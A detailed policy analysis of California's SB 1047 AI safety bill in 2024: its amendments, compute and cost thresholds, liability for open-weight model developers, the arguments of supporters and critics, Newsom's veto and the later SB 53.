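# Soumith Chintala's opposition to California's SB 1047 in 2024

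## What SB 1047 required and how it changed during 2024

Soumith Chintala co-created PyTorch, a standard open-source library for building and training machine-learning models. In 2024 he worked at Meta, which let anyone download several of its large language models. Much of the dispute over California's Senate Bill 1047 concerned developers who, like Meta, give their models away, and whether the bill would have discouraged them from doing so.

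SB 1047, formally the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a bill to regulate the largest AI models. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote it. Its sponsors (in California, the outside groups that promote a bill) were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The legislature passed it in August 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later, so none of its duties took effect. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists twelve versions between February and September, so an objection that was fair to the April text may not apply to the final one.

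### What the final text covered

The bill's duties applied to developers of "covered models", which it defined by training compute and cost. In the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a covered model was initially one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. Engineers usually count training compute in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The bill also counted operations on whole numbers.

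The bill also used the term "covered model derivative" for an unmodified copy of a covered model, a copy combined with other software, and some fine-tuned versions, meaning versions trained further to change what the model does. Earlier drafts had defined an "open-source artificial intelligence model". The final text has no such definition and no separate duties for releases of open-weight models, whose trained parameters (their "weights") anyone can download, run and modify. A developer who published the weights of a covered model therefore owed the same duties as one who kept them private.

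These requirements were meant to prevent "critical harm", which the bill defined narrowly. The term covered the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon resulting in mass casualties. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if the model conducted the attack or gave precise instructions for it. Losses on the same scale counted if a model caused them while acting with limited human oversight, through conduct that would be a crime involving intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a human did it. Other grave harms of comparable severity also counted. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harm that the developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model had neither caused nor materially enabled.

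### What a developer had to do

Most of the bill's requirements applied before training began. A developer had to have cybersecurity protections against theft, misuse and unsafe modification, and be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping training and every copy and derivative under its control. It also had to write a safety and security protocol setting out protections that would satisfy a duty of reasonable care. This is the ordinary negligence standard, which requires doing what a sensible person would have done to prevent a foreseeable harm. The protocol had to identify a testing procedure, explain how the tests dealt with later modifications of the model, and state the conditions for a shutdown. Senior staff were responsible for compliance with it. The developer had to publish a redacted copy and send one to the state Attorney General, who could demand the full version.

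Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance, the developer had to assess whether it was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. The developer had to record its tests in enough detail for an outsider to repeat them. It also had to take reasonable care to install safeguards and to make sure people could trace the model's actions back to the model. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the bill prohibited release.

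The developer would also have recurring duties after releasing a model. From 1 January 2026, an outside auditor would check compliance every year, and the developer would publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. The chief technology officer, or someone more senior, would have to sign a yearly statement of compliance. The developer would have 72 hours to report a safety incident to the Attorney General. Safety incidents included escaped or stolen weights and a model acting on its own initiative, if the event demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm.

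The whistleblower provisions were somewhat broader than the rest of the bill. A developer could not stop an employee from telling the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner about a breach, or punish one who did, and "employee" included contractors and unpaid safety advisers. The protection also applied to concerns about a model too small to be covered, if there was reasonable cause to believe it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers had to run an anonymous internal channel for such reports and send monthly updates to anyone who used it.

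The bill gave enforcement mainly to the Attorney General, who could sue for damages, injunctions and civil penalties. For a violation that caused death, injury, property loss or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the market cost of the compute used in training, and 30 percent for a later violation. For a model at the $100 million threshold, the maximum would be $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one.

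Beyond its rules for developers, the bill required operators of very large computing clusters to record which customers rented enough capacity to train a covered model, and to be able to shut down those customers' resources. It also called for a consortium to design CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster meant to widen access to computing power. CalCompute would be housed within the University of California if possible. Even if the bill had been signed, the cluster would still have needed funding in a future state budget.

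### From February to early June

Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 2 April, describes the version of 20 March, which differed greatly from the text above. It had no dollar threshold, and it covered any model that performed similarly to a 10^26-operation model on common benchmarks. Before training, a developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination", which meant reasonably excluding the possibility that the model had, or might come close to having, a hazardous capability. The developer certified the answer under penalty of perjury to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division. Developers who could not make the determination had to adopt a list of safeguards, including what the committee called a "kill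 switch", and could not train the model if an unreasonable risk remained.

According to the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* was amended further on 8, 16 and 30 April and on 16 May. The 8 April amendment followed an agreement between Wiener and the Judiciary Committee to delete the stray words "in 2024" from the definition of a covered model. The Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 on 21 May.

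The version of 5 June, the first that the Assembly printed, limited the bill to models whose training compute cost more than $100 million. It also treated a heavily fine-tuned model as a new model, and did not apply the shutdown duty to copies that people held under a standard public licence. MultiState's *California Committee Advances Major AI Legislation But with Changes* also gives June as the date of the narrowing to very large models and the shutdown change made in response to open-source developers. By then the positive safety determination had become a "limited duty exemption", which worked in much the same way. A developer who could give reasonable assurance that a model was safe was exempt from most of the duties.

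### The June and July amendments

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection made the largest revision to the bill before August. Its analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), explains each change. The committee approved the bill 8–0 on 18 June, and the amended text appeared on 20 June.

The committee's amendments abolished the exemption, so that every developer of a covered model would follow the same procedure. The California Chamber of Commerce, which led the business opposition, had pointed out that a developer could not know whether a model was safe without training it, and could not train it freely without first determining whether it was safe. The committee's staff agreed, noting that the bill called for the assessment before the model existed. The amendments also removed the duty to refrain from training but kept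 the prohibition on use and release. The objection that the bill made developers certify an untrained model was therefore accurate in May but outdated by the end of June.

The Chamber objected that requiring developers to build a shutdown capability into models that other people were running would impede open release. The committee redefined shutdown to exclude derivatives outside the developer's control, and its staff told the open-source community that downloaded models would contain no "immutable kill switch". The June wording did not fully support that assurance, because one of its items was "a covered model", with no mention of who controlled it. The final text removed the doubt by changing this item to "a covered model controlled by a developer".

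Other June changes made the bill stricter. Outside audits, previously voluntary, became mandatory from 2028. From 2027, the Frontier Model Division could reset the compute thresholds, under a new five-member Board of Frontier Models with one seat for the open-source community. The amendments also closed a loophole that let a developer copy its own model onto other hardware and call the copy an exempt derivative.

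Wiener had promised the committee that he would work further on enforcement and whistleblower protection with the Assembly Judiciary Committee. The Judiciary Committee passed the bill 9–1 on 2 July, and another amended version followed the next day.

### The August amendments

On 15 August the Assembly Appropriations Committee passed the bill 11–3 with a long set of amendments, which appeared in print on 19 August. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, by Nathan Calvin, has the fullest list of them. Calvin was counsel to one of the bill's sponsors and describes the changes favourably, but his list largely matches the final text.

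The amendments removed the proposed Frontier Model Division and gave its power to update the compute thresholds, issue guidance and regulate auditors to the state's existing Government Operations Agency. They also expanded the Board of Frontier Models from five members to nine. A statement of compliance to the Attorney General replaced the certification under penalty of perjury, though Calvin notes that existing law on false documents would still apply to the statement.

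The amendments replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout the bill. Originally, a developer's protocol had to provide reasonable assurance that the model would not pose an unreasonable risk, although the June text specified that this did not mean certainty. The final text instead made developers answerable for the care they took and listed factors for a court to weigh, such as how a developer's protocol compared with those of its peers. Under the amendments, someone who fine-tuned a covered model for less than $10 million would not count as its developer. Developers no longer had to specify before training which tests they would run, but they had to record the tests and their results before release. The amendments also removed a rule that would have required developers and cloud companies to publish uniform prices.

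The bill limited the large penalties tied to compute cost to violations that caused harm or an imminent risk. Calvin writes that this limit applied to all civil penalties, but the California Legislature kept a separate penalty for retaliating against whistleblowers. It also let the Attorney General seek an injunction without showing that harm had already occurred. The final text tightened the bill by moving the first compulsory audits up from 2028 to 2026, a change Calvin's list omits.

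### Supporters, opponents and the final votes

The best-known supporters were Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for their work on neural networks. *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, quotes or cites both at length. Elon Musk also backed the bill, as did the California council of the Service Employees International Union and AI safety groups such as Redwood Research. Opponents included the Chamber of Commerce and the trade associations TechNet and Chamber of Progress. By early August, AI researchers at seven University of California campuses, the University of Southern California and Stanford had also written a letter opposing the bill (CalChamber, 2024). Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li, Jeremy Howard and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, opposed it too, as did OpenAI. Anthropic told Wiener that it could not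 support the bill without amendments, while Microsoft took no position, according to the public broadcaster KQED. The August changes did not satisfy everyone who had asked for amendments. In a letter to the Assembly Speaker on 19 August, members of Congress said the changes added flexibility and clarity but still saw "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill" (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024).

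After final amendments on 22 August, the Assembly passed the bill on 28 August by 48 votes to 16. The Senate had to vote again because the text had changed since May, and it agreed to the Assembly's version on 29 August by 30 to 9. (These figures are from the legislative record; Wiener's press releases give 49–15 and 29–9.) The Senate margin had narrowed since the 32–1 vote in May, even though most of the changes in between had moved the bill closer to what its critics wanted.

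The bill reached Governor Newsom on 9 September. He vetoed it on 29 September, mainly because it used model size to decide who was covered. Senator Scott Wiener called the veto "a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations" in his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*.

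## Which developers the compute and cost thresholds covered

Some critics said SB 1047 would burden startups and universities, while Newsom objected that it ignored smaller models. Both complaints depend on how the bill defined a covered model, and that definition changed a good deal between April and June.

### The test and who could change it

As late as 16 April, the bill still included the performance test as an alternative to the 10^26 threshold, and the test used the performance of models trained "in 2024" as its standard. Training methods improve, so a given level of performance tends to need less compute each year. A fixed standard would probably have covered cheaper and cheaper models, including those of small developers.

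In June the legislature dropped the performance test and added the $100 million condition. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), a commentary that mostly defends the bill, explains that without this condition, the bill would have covered smaller companies as computing got cheaper. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) noted in July that the 10^26 figure matched the one in President Biden's executive order on AI, and that this much compute cost roughly $100 million.

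The final text of SB 1047 covered a model only if it met both the compute and cost thresholds, and it set a separate pair of thresholds for fine-tuning a covered model.

| Threshold | Applied to | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10^26 operations | Training a new model | Government Operations Agency, from 2027 |
| More than $100 million | Training a new model | Legislature only, apart from inflation |
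| At least 3 × 10^25 operations | Fine-tuning a covered model | Government Operations Agency, from 2027 |
| More than $10 million | Fine-tuning a covered model | Legislature only, apart from inflation |

The dollar figures covered only computing power, not salaries or data. The developer would estimate the cost from average cloud prices at the start of training. Eight business and policy groups objected to this in NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) because large customers negotiate discounts and the average price is hard to determine. The final text partly addresses the objection by accepting any figure "reasonably assessed by the developer", but the clause on penalties also uses average market prices and makes no such allowance.

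The bill's definition of fine-tuned models appears to contain a drafting mistake. Under SB 1047, a fine-tuned copy counted as a covered model derivative if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost *more* than $10 million. Under a literal reading, a copy fine-tuned for $1 million was neither a covered model derivative nor a new covered model. In their summaries, supporters nonetheless treat such a copy as the original developer's responsibility.

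The agency would have had to update the compute figures every year, according to the bill's text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). It would have had to consider federal thresholds, outside comments and the compute used to build any models found likely to cause a critical harm. The Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve each change. Neither body could have changed the dollar figures, which would have risen with California's consumer price index from 2026.

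### Llama 3.1 as a worked example

Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1 in July 2024, while the bill was before the Assembly. The largest version has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter per token:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This is 38 percent of the 10^26 line, so the largest open-weight model that Meta had released would not have been a covered model.

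Its training cost is harder to estimate. Meta's model card lists 30.84 million hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips, graphics processors (GPUs) built for AI. At $2 an hour, the training would have cost about $62 million. It would have passed $100 million at any price above $3.24 an hour, and cloud companies' prices for the same chip varied by more than the difference between those two rates. The groups behind the NetChoice letter therefore had reason to object that the cost test was uncertain, but cost did not affect whether the bill covered this model, because its training compute was well below the threshold.

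The bill did not cover Meta's existing models, but a successor trained with three times the compute would have exceeded the compute threshold, so Meta had reason to care about the bill.

### Whether falling costs would have widened coverage

The April text could reasonably be read as covering more and more developers as computing became cheaper, which was a frequent objection. Under the $100 million condition, cheaper computing would instead reduce the number of developers covered.

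If a GPU performs 4 × 10^14 operations per second in practice, slightly better than Meta achieved, reaching 10^26 operations would take about 69 million GPU hours and cost $139 million at $2 an hour. At that price, any model over the compute threshold would also be over the cost threshold. Below about $1.44 an hour, 10^26 operations would cost less than $100 million, so a developer could exceed the compute threshold without being covered. At $1 an hour, a model would need more than 1.4 × 10^26 operations to exceed both thresholds.

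Some supporters were unhappy about this. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that the compute requirement was "effectively" dead and that the law would now weaken over time. He expected the price of 10^26 operations to fall below $100 million during 2024, and cited rough estimates by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of $70 million, or $110 million on older, rented chips. These are lower than the $139 million above, mostly because such estimates depend heavily on the assumed price and efficiency of the chips.

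In a later post, *Guide to SB 1047*, Mowshowitz argued that regulators could exempt more models but could not meaningfully extend the bill. This is nearly right. If 10^26 operations still cost $139 million in 2027, the agency could have lowered the compute threshold to cover models trained with as few as about 7 × 10^25 operations. Models below that level would have cost less than the bill's $100 million minimum, so the agency could not have covered a startup spending $5 million. Brookings criticises the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz for claiming that the bill applied to fine-tuning regardless of training costs.

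Two open-weight models released soon after the veto, both among the strongest open models of their time, each used around 3 percent of the compute needed for coverage. The Chinese company DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. According to its technical report, DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, with 37 billion parameters active for each token, which implies about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run at $5.6 million, assuming $2 per GPU hour. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, had 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens, which implies about 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

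The bill could still have come to cover more companies, because AI budgets were rising much faster than consumer prices and more companies might have spent $100 million on one model. But those would have been wealthy companies, not the small developers the objection was meant to protect.

### The claim of harm to universities

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, made the best-known version of this claim in a *Fortune* commentary on 6 August, writing that the bill would deal "a death knell to academic AI" (Li, 2024). She argued that universities might themselves come under the bill, and that they would lose access to open models that companies had built.

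Li conceded much of the first argument, writing that academic models were below the threshold at the time, but that universities would come under the bill if governments rebalanced investment towards public research. The size of the gap matters here. A university laboratory with 64 high-end GPUs would be fairly well equipped. If it ran all of them for a full year at 4 × 10^14 operations per second each, it would reach:

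64 × (4 × 10^14) × (3.15 × 10^7 seconds) ≈ 8 × 10^23 FLOP

That is 0.8 percent of the threshold for a new model and less than 3 percent of the threshold for fine-tuning. The computing would cost about $1.1 million at $2 per GPU-hour. The laboratory would need about 7,900 such GPUs to reach 10^26 operations in a year. Li also described the threshold as a certain amount of compute *or* a cost of $100 million, but by then the bill required both.

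Yacine Jernite, a researcher at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, told Fortune (2024) that public or philanthropic organisations might train covered models too. The bill might not have applied to a state university, however. A developer had to be a "person", and the bill's definition of that word listed companies, corporations and other groups but ended with "any other nongovernmental organization". The University of California is a public body, but its Regents are legally a corporation, so a court might have read the definition either way. Private universities such as Stanford could not have claimed an exemption on this ground.

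The concern about direct coverage had been more reasonable in the spring. Safe Secure AI (2024), the bill's campaign site, published a letter on 20 May that acknowledged "good faith concerns" that the wording could burden academic researchers and promised to explore changes. The $100 million condition appeared about two weeks later.

The second argument is stronger because it does not depend on any university training a large model. Interpretability researchers, who study how models work internally, usually need the weights, and they depend on companies to publish those of the largest models. Li gave the example of computer science students who study open-weight models. In a letter published by R Street, a free-market think tank, a coalition acknowledged that the bill would not ban any existing open model. But it predicted that open models near the frontier would gradually disappear, which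 would hurt safety and interpretability research.

Researchers at the University of California and elsewhere made a similar case in their letter. CalChamber lists the letter's main concerns as a chilling effect on open releases, the "unscientific nature" of AI risk forecasting, and inadequate exemptions for open-weight models. Context Fund's *Impacts Analysis of California's SB 1047*, a page by opponents of the bill, counts 43 academics from California, 21 from elsewhere, and six people from industry among the signers. Context Fund also quotes a letter in which Caltech staff and alumni called the bill a significant threat to their ability to advance research.

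Three Berkeley professors, Ion Stoica, Joseph Gonzalez and Matei Zaharia, were the first to sign *Open Letter*, a petition asking Newsom to veto the bill. Gonzalez added a comment that the bill would kill the open development that AI research, including safety work, relies on. William Wang of UC Santa Barbara warned that it would divert resources from teaching and research on UC campuses. That would happen only if a campus had compliance costs, which is unlikely given the calculation above.

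Academics were divided over the bill. In August, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig and the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote to lawmakers calling it the "bare minimum for effective regulation", TIME reported.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises AI companies, replied to Li in *Dear Fei-Fei*. He objected that her article did not make clear how many of the requirements applied only above a training threshold, and added that the shutdown duty did not extend to open models once they had left the developer's control. Marcus was right about the intention, but the wording did not make it fully clear until later that month. His reply deals well with direct coverage and with the fear that someone would switch off a model in the middle of a student's project, but it does not address the possibility that a company would decide not to release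 the model at all.

Mowshowitz accepted that academics could lose access if companies held back dangerous models, but thought the loss would be small, because most academic work does not use frontier models and companies such as Anthropic give access to researchers who need it. This answers the concern only in part, because access through a company's service lets researchers query a model but does not normally let them inspect or change its weights. How much universities would have lost therefore depends on how many releases the bill would have prevented. Llama 3.1 was well under the threshold, so any loss would have begun with later, larger models.

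### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Newsom's main complaint was close to the opposite of Li's. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he wrote that the bill's focus on the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous. The natural remedy would be to regulate more developers, including some of the startups and laboratories that other critics wanted to protect.

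The criticism is partly fair. Compute is a convenient measure because a developer can estimate it before training begins, when nobody can yet test the model. More compute also tends to produce a more capable model. But compute is a poor guide to what a small model trained on, say, specialised biological data can do, and it doesn't account for better training methods, a weakness DeepSeek V3 later made obvious. The April performance test would have partly addressed these problems, but it would have left developers unsure whether they were covered. By removing it, the legislature made the bill more predictable for small developers but more open to Newsom's objection.

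He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He wrote that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. The bill's duties did depend on the model rather than its use, but they fell on the model's developer and concerned only critical harms. A shop that used a covered model to answer customers' emails would have had no duties under the bill.

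Critics of the bill had made several of these points. Context Fund had listed threats from less advanced models among the risks the bill missed. The groups behind the NetChoice letter wanted the state to regulate misuse instead of development, which is related but not identical to Newsom's preference for looking at how people deploy a system. His demand for rules based on "empirical evidence and science" resembles the position of Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee. According to CalChamber, Lofgren had written to Wiener on 7 August that the science of AI safety was in its infancy and that the bill favoured hypothetical risks over demonstrable ones.

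Newsom rejected the argument that there was no problem to solve. NetChoice had called the harms "entirely theoretical" in its letter, but he wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He thought a California-only law might well be justified if Congress did nothing. His veto message does not mention open-source software, open-weight models, the shutdown requirement or developers' liability, and it refers to academia only as a partner in future work. Newsom may have had these objections in mind when he warned against curtailing innovation, but he gave none of them as a reason for the veto.

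After the veto he proposed a group of researchers, led by Li, to develop guardrails for future legislation, Fortune (2024) reported.

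## Developer liability and the release of open models

Liability was probably the part of SB 1047 that mattered most to companies publishing open-weight models, though Newsom's veto message did not mention it. If a company published the weights of a covered model, a stranger could fine-tune it until the safeguards stopped working, and someone else could use the result to attack a power grid, causing $500 million of damage. The company could not recall the model. Whether it would have had to pay for the damage depends largely on the version of the bill.

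### The company's duties in the February text

As introduced, SB 1047 defined a "derivative model" as any copy of a model, modified or not, and set no limit on how much someone could change it. Only an "entirely independently trained" model fell outside the definition. The testing and safety duties applied to developers of original models, so responsibility would never have passed to someone who fine-tuned a copy, even if that person had spent $50 million doing so.

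Before training, the company had to decide whether it could make a positive safety determination. The stranger's changes mattered even at this stage, because "hazardous capability" included abilities that would appear only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model. A determination did not protect the developer if it ignored a reasonably foreseeable risk, such as one that the developer of a comparable model had identified before the release. Researchers already knew in early 2024 that fine-tuning could remove safeguards, so the company could hardly have claimed that the stranger's actions were unforeseeable.

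Without a positive determination, the company needed "reasonable safeguards and requirements" to stop people from causing critical harm with a derivative model. It also had to set reasonable requirements for people who built derivatives, presumably in its licence. The word "reasonable" left some room for argument. But no developer had a reliable way to publish weights that resisted fine-tuning, so a company that found a hazardous capability would probably have had to keep the weights private.

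Under the March version of the bill, a developer that made a wrong determination in good faith would count as compliant if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. This would have been little help to a company that had already published the weights, since other people would still be running the model.

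### When responsibility passed to the fine-tuner

The final text of SB 1047 required reasonable care instead of reasonable assurance, but a company still had to account for what other people might do with its model. Its tests had to assess "post-training modifications", which included fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards. The company also had to take reasonable care to prevent the original model and its derivatives from causing or materially enabling a critical harm.

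The final text did set a point where a fine-tuner became a developer with the full duties. The unsigned *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, which defends the bill, correctly says that anyone who fine-tuned a model with less than $10 million of compute had no obligations. The actual minimum was higher, because the fine-tuner also had to reach the compute threshold, which would cost about $42 million at the chip speed and $2 hourly price used earlier. Removing safeguards normally takes a tiny fraction of this, so in any realistic version of the example the company would have remained responsible.

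Even if a fine-tuner spent enough, the company would have kept some responsibility, because its protocol had to address the possibility that someone would use its model to create *another* covered model capable of causing a critical harm.

The drafting mistake in the definition of derivatives might have given the company a defence, because its lawyers could have argued that the bill did not cover a cheaply fine-tuned copy. I doubt a court would have accepted this, because critical harm also included harm that the original model had "materially enabled", and the stranger could not have made the altered copy without the original.

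### Who could sue, and for what

| | SB 1047 as introduced | SB 1047 as passed | Ordinary negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could sue the company | Attorney General | Attorney General | Anyone the attack injured |
| Main thing to prove | The company broke a duty in the bill | The company failed to take reasonable care, or released the model despite an unreasonable risk | The company owed the victim a duty of care, and its carelessness caused the injury |
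| Damages | Compensation for people harmed | Compensation, and punitive damages in serious cases | Compensation, and punitive damages in serious cases |
| Maximum civil penalty | 10% of development cost excluding labour, then 30% for later violations | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% for later violations | None |

Under the final text, the Attorney General would have had to prove more than the attacker's use of the company's model. If the attacker had used it only to write convincing emails to the grid's staff, the emails would probably not have counted as "precise instructions" for a cyberattack under the definition of critical harm. The company could also have argued that the instructions were reasonably available elsewhere. According to the section-by-section summary, judges were expected to ask whether the release was a "but-for cause" of the harm, meaning that the attack would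 not have happened without it.

The court would then have considered the company's conduct, including the quality of its safety protocol, whether it had followed the protocol, and how rigorously it had investigated the risks. A company that had fine-tuned its own model to remove the safeguards, tested the result and found little danger would have had a good defence, even if an attack later caused $500 million in damage. A company that had tested only the version with safeguards would have had a much weaker defence.

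A court could have awarded compensation for the whole $500 million loss, which would have been far more than the penalty. Open-source licences usually disclaim liability, but the company's licence could not have protected it, because the bill's final text voided any contract term that shifted liability for a violation to users in return for access.

Mowshowitz says fines were available when a violation caused or materially enabled a critical harm, but the large penalties also applied to violations that caused much smaller harms.

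### Whether this was new liability

In *An Open Letter to the AI Community*, Wiener (2024) argued that many critics wrongly believed nobody could sue AI developers under existing law. California's Civil Code already makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. It has no compute threshold or $500 million minimum, so someone injured by a developer's carelessness could sue without SB 1047. Wiener added that he had rejected automatic liability for harm, a licensing requirement and a right for the public to sue under the bill.

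A negligence claim would also have been difficult, because the grid's owner would have had to persuade a court that the company owed it a duty of care and that the deliberate acts of two strangers did not break the causal link between the release and the damage. Wiener acknowledged that this area of law was "new and unsettled", and said the bill would clarify developers' duties.

That was a fair description of the final text but less accurate in May, when the bill still required reasonable assurance. Even the final version would have added legal exposure. The Attorney General could have sought penalties, or an injunction before any harm occurred, with the company's test records as evidence.

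The bill might also have helped private plaintiffs. It gave them no new right to sue, but it preserved their existing rights, and California courts can presume negligence when a defendant's breach of a safety law causes the kind of injury the law was meant to prevent. The February text would have required the proposed Frontier Model Division to draft jury instructions for suits by injured individuals. Wiener was right that only the Attorney General could enforce the bill, but its effect on other lawsuits could have been larger than he suggested in his letter.

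### The objection from open-source developers

Howard, who runs the AI laboratory Answer.AI, criticized an early version of the bill in a submission to its authors, *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*. He compared a model to a word processor, a calculator or a web browser, whose creator cannot ensure that nobody ever uses it for harm. If creators were liable for such harm, he argued, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams could make these tools. He also thought this would reduce safety, because fewer outsiders could examine models for problems and a few companies would control the technology. He wanted the state to regulate high-risk uses instead.

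In a letter of 8 August, Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) made a similar comparison, writing that the developer of a word processor cannot provide reasonable assurance that nobody will use it to draft a ransom note. Mozilla makes the Firefox browser, and EleutherAI is a non-profit group that trains and publishes open models. The three organisations supported CalCompute and the bill's general aims, but objected to making developers identify tests that would give reasonable assurance about derivatives. They also complained that the bill defined reasonable assurance mainly by what it was not.

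The comparison between an open model and a word processor is accurate about control, since neither developer can supervise users. It works less well for the harms in the bill, because a criminal can write a ransom note almost as easily by hand, whereas SB 1047 concerned models that materially helped someone cause a catastrophe. Wiener made this distinction in his letter, saying that a search engine can already explain how to make a bomb, but a future model might help someone design a new biological weapon.

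Meta, Chintala's employer, made a more practical objection. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* quotes a letter to Wiener from Rob Sherman, a Meta vice president. Sherman wrote that the bill placed "unrealistic obligations on open source providers" and required them to meet standards that did not exist. For example, he said the bill's safety tests had no established benchmarks. Wiener replied that the bill did not ban open sourcing.

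Wiener gave a fuller answer when Lofgren raised the same problem. In his *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, he cited draft guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and safety commitments that AI companies had made at a summit in Seoul. He argued that a legislature that waited for completely clear standards would never act. This is reasonable, but draft guidance would not have told an open developer how much testing of fine-tuned versions was enough, and a jury might have had to decide that after an attack.

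### The shutdown dispute and the other amendments

The dispute over shutdown was partly about poor drafting. Wiener wrote in his May letter that the duty applied only while a model remained in its developer's possession, which he thought favoured open developers over closed ones. But the February definition covered all copies on computers in the custody, control or possession of "a person", without saying that this person had to be the developer. Open-source developers therefore had some reason to worry that it included downloaded copies. The final wording removed this doubt, so the company in the example would not have needed a way to switch off the stranger's copy.

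The August amendments also addressed much of the letter from Mozilla and its partners, including the complaints about reasonable assurance and specifying tests in advance. The organisations had wanted a broader definition of open-source AI, but the final text did not include one. Howard had complained about ambiguous "covered guidance", which the February text required some developers to implement in full. The final text required developers only to consider guidance and industry best practices.

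Under the amended bill, the original developer would still be responsible for foreseeable changes that others made to its model. As Newsom's decision approached, the AI Alliance, a group of companies and research institutions that IBM and Meta launched in 2023, said its concerns from May remained. It still expected the bill to burden open-source development and limit startups' access to advanced models.

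### Whether companies would have stopped publishing weights

A developer that releases its model's weights can no longer monitor users, block some of them or fix a failed safeguard, as a company that keeps its weights private can. The final text of SB 1047 applied the same standard to both, but an open developer would have found it harder to meet if tests showed that a fine-tuned version of its model could be dangerous. In that case, keeping the weights private would have been the safest legal choice.

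Bengio (2024), in *California’s AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, largely accepted this consequence. He wrote that compliance would "not be a trivial box-checking exercise" for open models much more advanced than those of the time. Bengio had long supported open source but did not think it was always good. He cited an open model that people were using to generate child pornography on a massive scale. Its terms of use prohibited this, but the developer could not withdraw the copies. Wiener's office helped arrange the article, which appeared in *Fortune*.

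The example supports Bengio's point that a release is irreversible. It is weaker evidence for SB 1047, because the bill did not list that harm and the model was almost certainly far below the compute threshold. Mowshowitz argues more bluntly that a developer that cannot meet the standard with an open model should not release it. On this view, preventing some releases would be an intended effect of the bill.

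I find this persuasive for a model that clearly gives attackers dangerous new abilities, but a model with ambiguous test results is a harder case. A company may earn little directly from publishing weights, so the risk of paying hundreds of millions of dollars could outweigh the benefit even if its lawyers expected to win. Some models that were safe enough to publish might therefore have stayed private.

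Some evidence suggested that companies would react this way. In the letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats, Lofgren warned that companies might not release models in California, and noted that Meta had recently decided to withhold advanced multimodal systems (which handle images as well as text) from Europe. Meta blamed the unpredictability of European regulation, so its decision shows that it would withhold a model over legal uncertainty, but is weaker evidence of how it would have responded to a duty of reasonable care in California.

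### What SB 53 kept

A year after the veto, Newsom signed a narrower bill by Wiener, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). *SB 53 (Wiener)*, by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), describes the bill as it stood shortly before it passed.

SB 53 kept SB 1047's 10^26 threshold, its plan for CalCompute and the idea of a published safety plan. It also kept incident reports, but gave developers 15 days instead of 72 hours to file most of them. It narrowed whistleblower protection by excluding contractors. The fullest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, while smaller developers of equally large models mainly have to publish a basic report on each model.

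The legislature left out SB 1047's duty of reasonable care, its ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, its shutdown requirement, its mandatory audits, and its checks on cloud customers. A large developer must follow its own published plan and must not make materially false statements about it, but the law does not specify how safe a model must be. The maximum civil penalty is $1 million.

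The company in the example would face much less legal risk under SB 53. Publishing weights counts as deployment, so the company would have to publish a report that included a summary of its risk assessments. But the law defines catastrophic risk by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, and it covers cyberattacks only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight. A $500 million attack directed by a person would fall outside that definition. The grid's owner could still sue for negligence.

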